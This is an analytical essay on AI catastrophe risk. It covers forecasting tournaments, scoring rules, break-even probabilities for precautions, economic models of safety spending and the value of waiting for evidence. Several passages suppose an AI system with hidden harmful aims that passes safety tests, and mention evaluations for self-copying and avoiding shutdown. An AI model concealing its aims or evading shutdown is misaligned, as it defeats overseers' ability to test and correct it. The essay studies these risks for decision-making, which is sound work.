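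The number of forecasts needed to tell F and G apart depends on the scoring method. A logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If ε is G's minimum of 1%, the two forecasters differ only on a fraction ε of the questions. On those, F's average advantage is roughly proportional to ε with the logarithmic score and to ε² with the Brier score. Averaged over all the questions, it is proportional to ε² and ε³ respectively. This is tiny compared with the effect of luck, which shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts, so the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. That is about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier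 score.

Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they conclude that a habit of exaggerating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable", because the result depends on F and G answering different questions. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a similar calculation, about a hundred thousand questions would then be enough to detect the habit with the logarithmic score. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. More simply, if somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, since accurate 1% forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time.

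Researchers could record how accurately forecasters predict rare events in general. This would reveal forecasters who exaggerate every risk, but it could not show whether someone who is accurate about floods and bank failures is also accurate about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure between several low figures has a reason to choose a higher one. They add that the rules reward people for reporting the average of their estimates, which a few high values can pull well above the median. But a decision requires the average. An adviser who gives equal weight to two theories, one implying a 20% risk and the other almost none, should report about 10%, even though neither theory implies that figure.

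### Whether a government can do without a number

The government in the invented case has to approve the system, hold it back or refuse it. If it approves the system at once because nobody can justify a probability, it is acting as if the probability were low. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the AI debate with the case of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers gave warnings before it was lost but had no large statistical trials to support them. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options.

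Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial answer by recommending policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay points out that this is a confident claim about a quantity they say nobody can estimate.

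They also argue on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they examine only how forecasters might exaggerate the risk. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws, and favours choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome. Whoever is right, the principle concerns who should have to prove their case, and it gives no reason to think that the probability is low.

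### What forecasters have said

The most elaborate attempt to gather judgements about such risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records of short-range prediction. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments. Since nobody could check the long-range answers for decades, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

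Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates differed even more within each group than between the two medians. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, while another quarter gave estimates too close to zero to show on the chart.

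Months of argument changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views once the prospect of an embarrassing result is remote. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

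Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background reading listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, so some participants may have stayed close to that figure. The wording of a question can also affect the answers. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very unlikely events. In the discussion under its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but nobody there knew how much weaker.

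In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reports on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. The more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the long run than the less accurate ones, so the results don't show whose estimates of catastrophe deserve more trust.

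The errors about AI progress have some bearing on the risk. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster gave 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. The experts gave 6%, compared with 2%. So by their own reasoning, superforecasters who came to expect AGI sooner should have raised their estimates of the danger, though not to the experts' level.

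Expectations of AI's impact have risen. Since 2025, the institute has surveyed a new group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in spring 2026 it repeated a question about AI's likely impact by 2040, using a ten-point scale that compares technologies by their effect on society. Over nine months, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, roughly halving the difference between the two groups.

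The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's newest estimates of catastrophe, which come from a survey in May and June 2026. Participants estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate assuming that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another assuming that by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The tournament's questions had also covered deaths on this scale.

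| Who answered | Assumption about AI progress | Median chance of the catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | none | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | none | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026 | slow | 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | rapid | 10% |

The table shows that an assumption about the speed of progress can change an answer about as much as the choice of whom to ask. That assumption is one of the more useful things to separate out because people can check it as the years pass. The table can't show whether opinion has shifted, since the 2026 panel consists of different people.

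A single survey's result can depend on which average is reported and who chose to answer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, probably so high in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. A government that quotes such figures should say who chose to answer.

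Disagreement between experts also understates how unsure they are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes only about half of the total variation in expert forecasts to this disagreement. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which is left out when a survey reports one figure per person.

### Why the two sides stay apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI worked together to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned experts, whom the institute recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and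 colleagues (2025) published the study in *Risk Analysis*.

At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the two sides still disagreed, because each could summarise the other's case well.

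The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, and they expected the answer to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

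Bayes' rule helps explain why a single test result changes these estimates so little. To raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 20%, a result would have to be about 200 times as probable if the danger were real as if it were not. Few test results are that decisive. If their likelihood ratios are closer to 2 or 3, both sides can interpret every result correctly and still be far apart in 2030, mostly because they started with different priors.

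The two sides based those priors on different past cases. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants noted that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Yet both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also close, with sceptics giving a 30% chance and concerned participants a 40% chance to at least one of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon things could go wrong.

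In a related study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who each gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability substantially. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own probability of extinction. Multiplying the size of the change an answer would cause by the chance of getting that answer gives a measure of how informative the question is expected to be, so an event that would change the probability greatly but will almost certainly not happen scores low.

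Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. That figure is very rough because only eight people rated the questions, and the method takes a lot of work. But a government could use a simpler version, asking each adviser which events in the next few years would most change their estimate.

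The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It scored 6.34% of the maximum, which is the score for a question that would reveal for certain whether the extinction would happen. A question about developers having to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million, scored 1.59%. So even in a deliberate search for early evidence, the most informative event was itself a disaster, and the less harmful events were much less informative.

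### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Sometimes experts do have a theory that gives an extremely small probability. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating, some people feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists published no figure for this risk, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

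Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made an arithmetical mistake. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

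Suppose that the argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The second part is then 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ times as large as the physicist's figure, so the physicist's figure hardly affects the total. More precise calculations within the same theory would not help, but a separate argument for safety would, provided that it did not share the first one's weak points. Ord and his co-authors conclude that the collider's risks are larger than the official estimates, though the risks may still be small.

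The same reasoning limits how far the developer of the new system can reassure the advisers. Suppose the developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million. The advisers think there is a 5% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, in which case they would return to their initial estimate of 10%. Their estimate should then be about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the developer's figure. To get much lower, they would need more confidence in the argument or a lower initial estimate.

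Confident predictions of disaster need the same correction. If somebody argues that catastrophe is 99% certain, and the advisers give the argument an even chance of being sound, their estimate should be about 55%. Doubt about an argument, whether it is alarming or reassuring, moves the estimate towards what the advisers would have believed without it. The effect is greatest for extreme figures. A forecaster who says 3% based on general judgement should already have allowed for being wrong, so a reader who allows again for model error may count the same doubt twice.

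### Stating a range and what it rests on

A single percentage does not show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the evidence guarantees only one side with a star and allows as many as four. Lohn calls the lower limit, 1/6, belief and the upper limit, 4/6, plausibility. The gap between them comes from ignorance about the hidden sides.

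Lohn suggests asking experts for three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and so be claiming strong evidence on both sides. The expert might also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, where the ratio is still one to three but almost all of the total is ignorance. A policymaker can learn which is meant by asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

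The three numbers are not enough to decide what to do, and when experts contradict one another, belief and plausibility are not always the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities. The advisers still need a central figure to compare options. But the government should know whether that figure is based on good evidence or is just a midpoint, because one good study could change a midpoint a great deal.

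A forecaster also has to state what they assume the government will do. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observes that forecasts of AI catastrophe rarely make this clear. If astronomers say that an asteroid will probably miss because people will deflect it, nobody should conclude that deflecting it is unnecessary. In the invented case, the probability is 10% if the government approves the system now, but 7.5% if it first imposes the hold, which prevents a quarter of the catastrophes. A forecaster who thought the two choices equally likely would say 8.75%, which is wrong for both.

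The advisers' weakest figure is the 50% probability that the system has harmful aims. If reasonable people could put it anywhere between 10% and 90%, and the other three figures stayed the same, the probability of catastrophe would be between 2% and 18%. The advisers could then tell the government: "If you approve the system now, we put the chance of a catastrophe at about 10%, but reasonable advisers could say anything from 2% to 18%. The range is this wide because we have mostly judgement to go on about the system's aims, and more clean results from the same kind of test would hardly narrow it. Our other three figures draw on trials of concealment, hacking and monitoring, but they could be wrong too, so the true range is somewhat wider."

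## Comparing the cost of needless caution with the cost of catastrophe

An estimate that the probability of catastrophe lies between 2% and 18% may be precise enough for the government to choose between approving the system and holding it back for a year. The government only needs to know whether the true probability is above or below the break-even probability.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the government approves the system at once. A safe system is worth +30 and a catastrophe −170, so the average value of immediate approval is

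30 × (1 − p) − 170 × p = 30 − 200p

The hold costs 1 and prevents a quarter of the catastrophes, which leaves a probability of 0.75p. Its average value is

30 − 200 × 0.75p − 1 = 29 − 150p

The hold is better when 50p is greater than 1, which means when p is above 2%.

The same reasoning works for any precaution. Suppose it costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk, and that a catastrophe is worse than a good outcome by L. The precaution then saves p × r × L on average, so it is worth its cost when

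p > C / (rL)

In the invented case L is 200, the distance from +30 to −170, and the formula gives 1 / (0.25 × 200), or 2%.

Suppose one government starts from a prior of 3%, the median estimate of extinction that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, and another starts from 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. On average, the first government gains 0.5 by imposing the hold, and the second loses 0.81. The two governments should therefore act differently, even if they have read the same test results and agree about every cost.

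Refusing the system permanently removes all the risk but gives up the whole +30, far more than the hold does. Refusal therefore beats immediate approval only when p is above 30 / (1 × 200), or 15%, and beats the hold only when p is above about 19%. At the advisers' initial estimate of 10%, the hold is worth 14 on average, approval 10 and refusal 0. The hold is at least as good as both alternatives for any p between 2% and 18%, so the government doesn't need the advisers to narrow their range before making this decision.

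A justified precaution will usually look wasteful afterwards. If the government faced 1,000 such decisions, each with a 3% probability of catastrophe, about 970 of the systems would have been safe without a hold. Holding all 1,000 would prevent seven or eight of the roughly 30 catastrophes. The holds would cost 1,000 and avoid losses of about 1,500, even though more than 99% of them would prevent nothing.

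### How much evidence is enough

Long before anyone applied the question to AI, philosophers of science argued about whether the evidence needed to accept a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on the seriousness of a mistake. People should demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that way.

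In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should state probabilities and leave acceptance to whoever has to act. A test might make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability could be high enough for vaccinating monkeys but too low for vaccinating children, and scientists can't tell from the hypothesis which use people have in mind. The break-even formula follows Jeffrey's division of labour, since the advisers supply p and the government decides how bad the outcomes are.

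In practice the division is hard to keep. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) describes a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a pollutant, and looked for cancer. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver three times over the next twelve years and counted different numbers of tumours. In the last evaluation, seven experts could not agree and decided by majority vote. Counting borderline growths as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while counting them as harmless makes it more likely that people will be exposed to a real danger. Regulators usually see only the totals. AI evaluators make similar choices when they decide, for example, how to classify an attack by a model that seemed to believe it was in a simulation.

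Douglas concludes that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error at such points. But if a government then applies a break-even probability, the severity of the harm can be counted twice. Suppose an adviser believes the probability of catastrophe is 1% but reports 3% because a catastrophe would be so terrible. The hold then passes the 2% test, although the figure of 200 for L already includes that severity. Advisers can avoid this by reporting the results under each reasonable classification and letting the government apply the costs once.

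### A low bar for attention and a higher one for action

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the greater the possible damage, the less probable a danger has to be before people can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed warnings of extinction from AI as fearmongering. Some leading AI researchers were giving those warnings, and Price argues that anyone who dismisses them should first ask how likely the dismissal is to be wrong, and whether that probability is low enough for a danger of this size. On this view, those who dismiss the warnings carry the heavier burden of proof. Hospitals and courts also accept more of one kind of error to avoid a worse one. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out to be well to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting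 the innocent.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard of safety. There are roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is about one in ten million per flight. Price offers this figure as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of a disaster that threatens the human species.

The slogan is good advice about what to investigate, since taking a warning seriously takes little effort. It is less helpful for deciding on expensive measures, because the probability needed to justify them also depends on what they cost and how well they work. For the break-even probability in the invented case to be one in ten million, L would have to be 40 million instead of 200. The aviation figure also leaves out what people would lose by staying on the ground. Economists have tried to include both sides, and some of their answers are millions of times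 higher than Price's.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford University economist Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on a life when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year's economic output per head, about $85,000, but the risk is to all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 of them. The sum is large even if people place no value on future generations. Jones compares the danger with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

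Being willing to pay $100,000 to remove a risk is no reason to pay it for something that leaves most of the risk in place. Jones therefore builds a model in which people spend a share of their income on safety over a period of years, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or does not. In slightly simplified notation, the risk that remains is

δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ᶻ]

where z is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. The other symbols, and the ranges from which Jones drew values for simulations, are as follows.

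| Quantity | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending (δ) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the catastrophe would happen (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

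With the baseline values, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also value one future generation as large as the present population. In 65.1% of 10 million simulations, the best amount was at least 1% of GDP a year, which is more than $310 billion for the United States (Stanford GSB, 2026). In another 33.1%, it was zero. These percentages reflect the ranges that Jones chose, not the probability that such spending would be worthwhile, because there are no data showing that, say, 50% effectiveness is as likely as 5%.

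Jones also derives an approximate condition for spending nothing:

ξ × T × W < 1

W is what people would pay to eliminate the removable part of the risk, measured in years of GDP. This calculation values a life at about 120 years' GDP, because people will have fewer years left when the catastrophe occurs in ten years and because the model discounts the future slightly. Half of the initial 1% risk is removable, so W is 0.6. The baseline result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, well above the limit. The result would be 0.6 if spending were five times less effective, or 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1%, and in either case the right amount to spend would be zero.

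The March 2025 draft that contains these figures appears to have a mistake that makes a large difference. The condition includes the number of years, T, because ten years of spending reduce the risk more than one year does. But ten years of spending also cost ten times as much, and the model seems to count only one year's cost. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about 0.4 years' GDP when a life is worth 120 years' GDP per person. With the full cost included, T drops out of the condition, the baseline gives 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the best amount is zero. Jones's 15.8% would then be right for an initial risk of 10% instead of 1%, and the 8.3% for a risk of 5% instead of 0.5%.

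The break-even formula leads to the same conclusion for the smaller proposal to spend 1% of GDP a year. Over ten years this would cost a tenth of a year's GDP. On Jones's baseline assumptions it would remove about 3.3% of the risk, so the break-even probability is 0.1 / (0.033 × 120), or about 2.5%. Counting one future generation, which triples the loss in the model, would lower that to about 0.8%. If the money removed a fifth of the risk, the break-even probability would be about 0.4% even without counting future generations.

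Heavy spending can therefore still be justified after the correction, but only if the risk is higher than 1%, future people count for something, or money reduces risk more effectively than the baseline assumes. The last is quite possible for early spending. The model assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, and the first few billion dollars could well do more good per dollar, since people would presumably fund the most promising work first. Jones told Stanford GSB that the right figure is far larger than anything people spend now. That may be true, but the simulations support it less strongly than they seem to.

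### How much risk the benefits could justify

The spending model assumes that people will build advanced AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when they should use it at all, given that it could make everyone much richer or kill everyone. In a simple version of Jones's model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it until the lives at risk are worth more than the extra growth.

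The answer depends heavily on how fast additional wealth loses its value. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, however rich people already are. Jones finds that, with a 1% annual risk of extinction, it would then be best to run the AI for 40 years, making people about 55 times richer but with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. Raising the annual risk to 2% is enough to make it best not to start.

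Many economists think the value of extra wealth falls faster than this. They measure the rate with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who are less willing to gamble for more wealth. At a coefficient of 2, Jones's scale puts the quality of life at 6 with today's average consumption, 6.5 with twice as much, and 7 with infinite consumption. Somebody at 6 should not risk much for a chance of at most 7, especially since ordinary growth would bring part of the improvement anyway. Even if AI brought infinite consumption immediately, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would be 7.1%.

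A second version of the model treats the risk as a single gamble and compares annual growth of 10% with AI to 2% without it. It also allows for AI to cure diseases and halve the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | AI brings faster growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% |
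| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make so much difference because extra years don't lose value as extra wealth does. A person with a hundred times today's income would gain little from another dollar but much from another year of life. Jones describes longer life and the risk of extinction as being "in the same units". A short calculation gives the figure of roughly 25%. The model discounts the future by 1% a year, and the risk of dying adds another 1%, so a life is worth 1 / 0.02, or 50 discounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 / 0.015, or about 67. A 25% chance of losing everything reduces 67 back to 50, so longer life alone justifies a risk of up to 25%, and the extra wealth justifies any further risk the model accepts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly compares AI to risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise die.

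Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result about wealth with a different model. They find very little tolerance of extinction risk when the coefficient is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth, and much more tolerance when it is 1 or below.

Several of Jones's assumptions make the gamble look better than many people would consider it. The model treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger. Jones acknowledges that many people regard extinction as worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower it. If AI brings wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, that extra weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI does lengthen lives, future people benefit too, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable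 risk rises above 90%.

For a government, the model's most important limitation is that it offers only two choices, to use the AI now or never to use it. Jones notes that it might be better to wait until people can make it safer. In the invented case, refusing the system for good is worthwhile only if the risk is above 15%, so a 10% risk is acceptable if permanent refusal is the only alternative. But 10% is five times the level at which the hold becomes worthwhile. A finding that society should accept a one-in-four risk if it had no other way to get the benefits therefore does not count against a measure that would reduce the risk at little loss.

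### What a large possible loss cannot supply

Making the loss ten times worse would lower the hold's break-even probability from 2% to 0.2%. A government with a prior of 0.38% would then have a reason to impose the hold, but no more reason than before to think the system dangerous. Douglas, following the philosopher Carl Hempel, argues that values help to decide how much evidence is enough but are not evidence for or against a hypothesis. Someone who answers every doubt about the probability by repeating how terrible extinction would be has argued for a low threshold, but still has to show that the probability exceeds it.

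The size of the loss can also depend on other dangers. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner argue that people who expect extinction become more impatient, because they are less likely to live to enjoy the results of any sacrifice. A greater threat can therefore reduce the incentive to invest in preventing it. They offer this partly to explain why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes. In the break-even formula, this effect would make L smaller, because a precaution is worth less if something else is likely to destroy the future it protects.

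People who argue about AI risk usually discuss the probability and size of the loss much more than r, the fraction of the risk that a precaution removes, but r matters just as much. If the hold still costs 1 and the loss is still 200, the break-even probability changes with r as follows.

| Fraction of the risk that the hold removes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 25% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
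| 1% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 100% |

If the hold removes less than 0.5% of the risk, it is not worth imposing even when catastrophe is otherwise certain. A precaution can also create risks, for instance by letting a less careful developer get ahead, so r must be the net share of the risk removed.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is one of the few attempts to calculate what fraction of the risk a precaution removes. It models a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In one scenario this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which removes 32% of the risk. In a milder scenario it lowers the probability from 25% to 14%, which removes 44%. The measure cuts the accumulated danger by nearly half in both scenarios, but when the danger is very high, half of it is still enough to make catastrophe likely. Extra time is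 useful only if safety research produces better protection, and these results rest on assumptions about how well it does so. Gan says in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured this.

The lack of a decisive test makes both p and r uncertain. If the advisers cannot tell whether a system has hidden harmful aims, they will also struggle to tell whether a year of further work has removed them. Someone who believes that a dangerous system would pass every available test needs an argument for assuming that the hold will prevent a quarter of catastrophes. Better monitoring and limits on what the system can reach avoid much of this difficulty, because they do not depend on correcting its aims and people can test at least some of them in advance.

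Since p and r enter the formula only as a product, the government can check how wrong its advisers could be before the decision changes. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 200, the hold is worthwhile if p × r is above 0.5%. The advisers' estimate is 10% × 25%, or 2.5%. Either figure alone could be nearly five times too high and the hold would still be worthwhile. If both were three times too high, the product would be about 0.28%, and the government would do better to approve the system at once.

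## Working out what could be learned by waiting

The calculation so far includes only one benefit of the one-year hold, that the extra work makes some dangerous systems safe. A year might also bring evidence about whether this particular system is dangerous, which the government could act on before approving anything. To isolate this second benefit, suppose that the hold makes no system safer, so that it still costs 1 but its only possible benefit is information.

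### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much better people can expect a decision to turn out because they learn something before making it. At a 10% probability of catastrophe, approving the system now is worth 10 on average. Suppose that a perfect test will become available after a year. There is a 90% chance that it will show the system is safe, in which case the government will approve it and gain 30; otherwise the government will refuse it and end up with 0. The average is 27, which is 17 more than approving now, so the information is worth 17. Holding the system for a year reduces the average by 1, so waiting is worth 26 overall.

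Real tests miss things. If a test catches a share d of dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm, waiting for it is worth

0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 170 − 1 = 26 − 17(1 − d)

This is more than 10 once d exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. The threshold is low because the test only has to stop a catastrophe occasionally, not reassure anybody.

Even the weak test described earlier, which 90% of dangerous systems and 99% of safe systems pass, justifies waiting a year. Waiting is worth 10.4, slightly more than approving at once, because the test catches one dangerous system in ten. False alarms can easily reverse this. If the test failed 5% of safe systems rather than 1%, waiting would be worth only about 9.4.

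Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on the prior. If the government would otherwise approve the system, waiting is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe multiplied by d is above 1/170, or about 0.6%. At a prior of 2%, the test would have to catch at least 29% of dangerous systems. At 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction, even a perfect test would not justify waiting a year. Above 15%, the government would otherwise refuse the system, so the test is useful because it might lead the government to approve a safe one. At 18%, waiting is better than refusal if the test catches at least 23% of dangerous systems.

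In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

The main step is easy to see with a test that catches half of all dangerous systems. A government that approves the system whatever the result gets 18.5 on average from the cases where the system passes and −8.5 from the cases where it fails, which makes 10. A government that looks at the result can approve after a pass and refuse after a failure, which gives 18.5 + 0. It could still have approved in both cases, so looking cannot leave it worse off. If f(j, k) is what act j contributes to the expected value when the test gives result k, then

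Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side picks the best act for each result, while the right side picks one act for all of them. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result, in which case the evidence is worthless for that decision. For example, if a study could only move the advisers' estimate from 10% to 6% or 14%, and the government would approve in either case, the study has no value for its choice between approval and refusal.

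Good's theorem applies to people who have definite probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule and maximise expected value. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not extend to people with imprecise probabilities, so a government whose advisers will give only a range of probabilities cannot rely on it. The theorem also covers only free evidence, and a year's hold is not free. Whether the hold is worthwhile depends on d.

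### The premium on a reversible choice

Economists reached a related result while studying the destruction of wild places. Someone who preserves a valley this year can still dam it next year, but someone who builds the dam cannot get the valley back. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published analyses of such choices in 1974. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) summarises their result, known as the irreversibility effect. When benefits are uncertain, investment is irreversible and people can expect to learn more, there is a reason to delay that an ordinary comparison of averages leaves out. The result covered all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development.

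Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value for the extra worth a reversible choice has because people can act on what they learn later. According to Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, it corrects a common mistake in cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts replace an uncertain future benefit with its average and plan for both the present and the future as if nobody could change the plan later.

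In the invented case, an analyst who made this mistake would value waiting a year at 9, which is the 10 from approving the system anyway minus 1 for the delay. Going ahead now is worth 10, so the analyst would recommend immediate approval. But if a perfect test is on the way, waiting is worth 26. The quasi-option value is the difference, 17, and the analyst should add it to the 9 before comparing the two choices.

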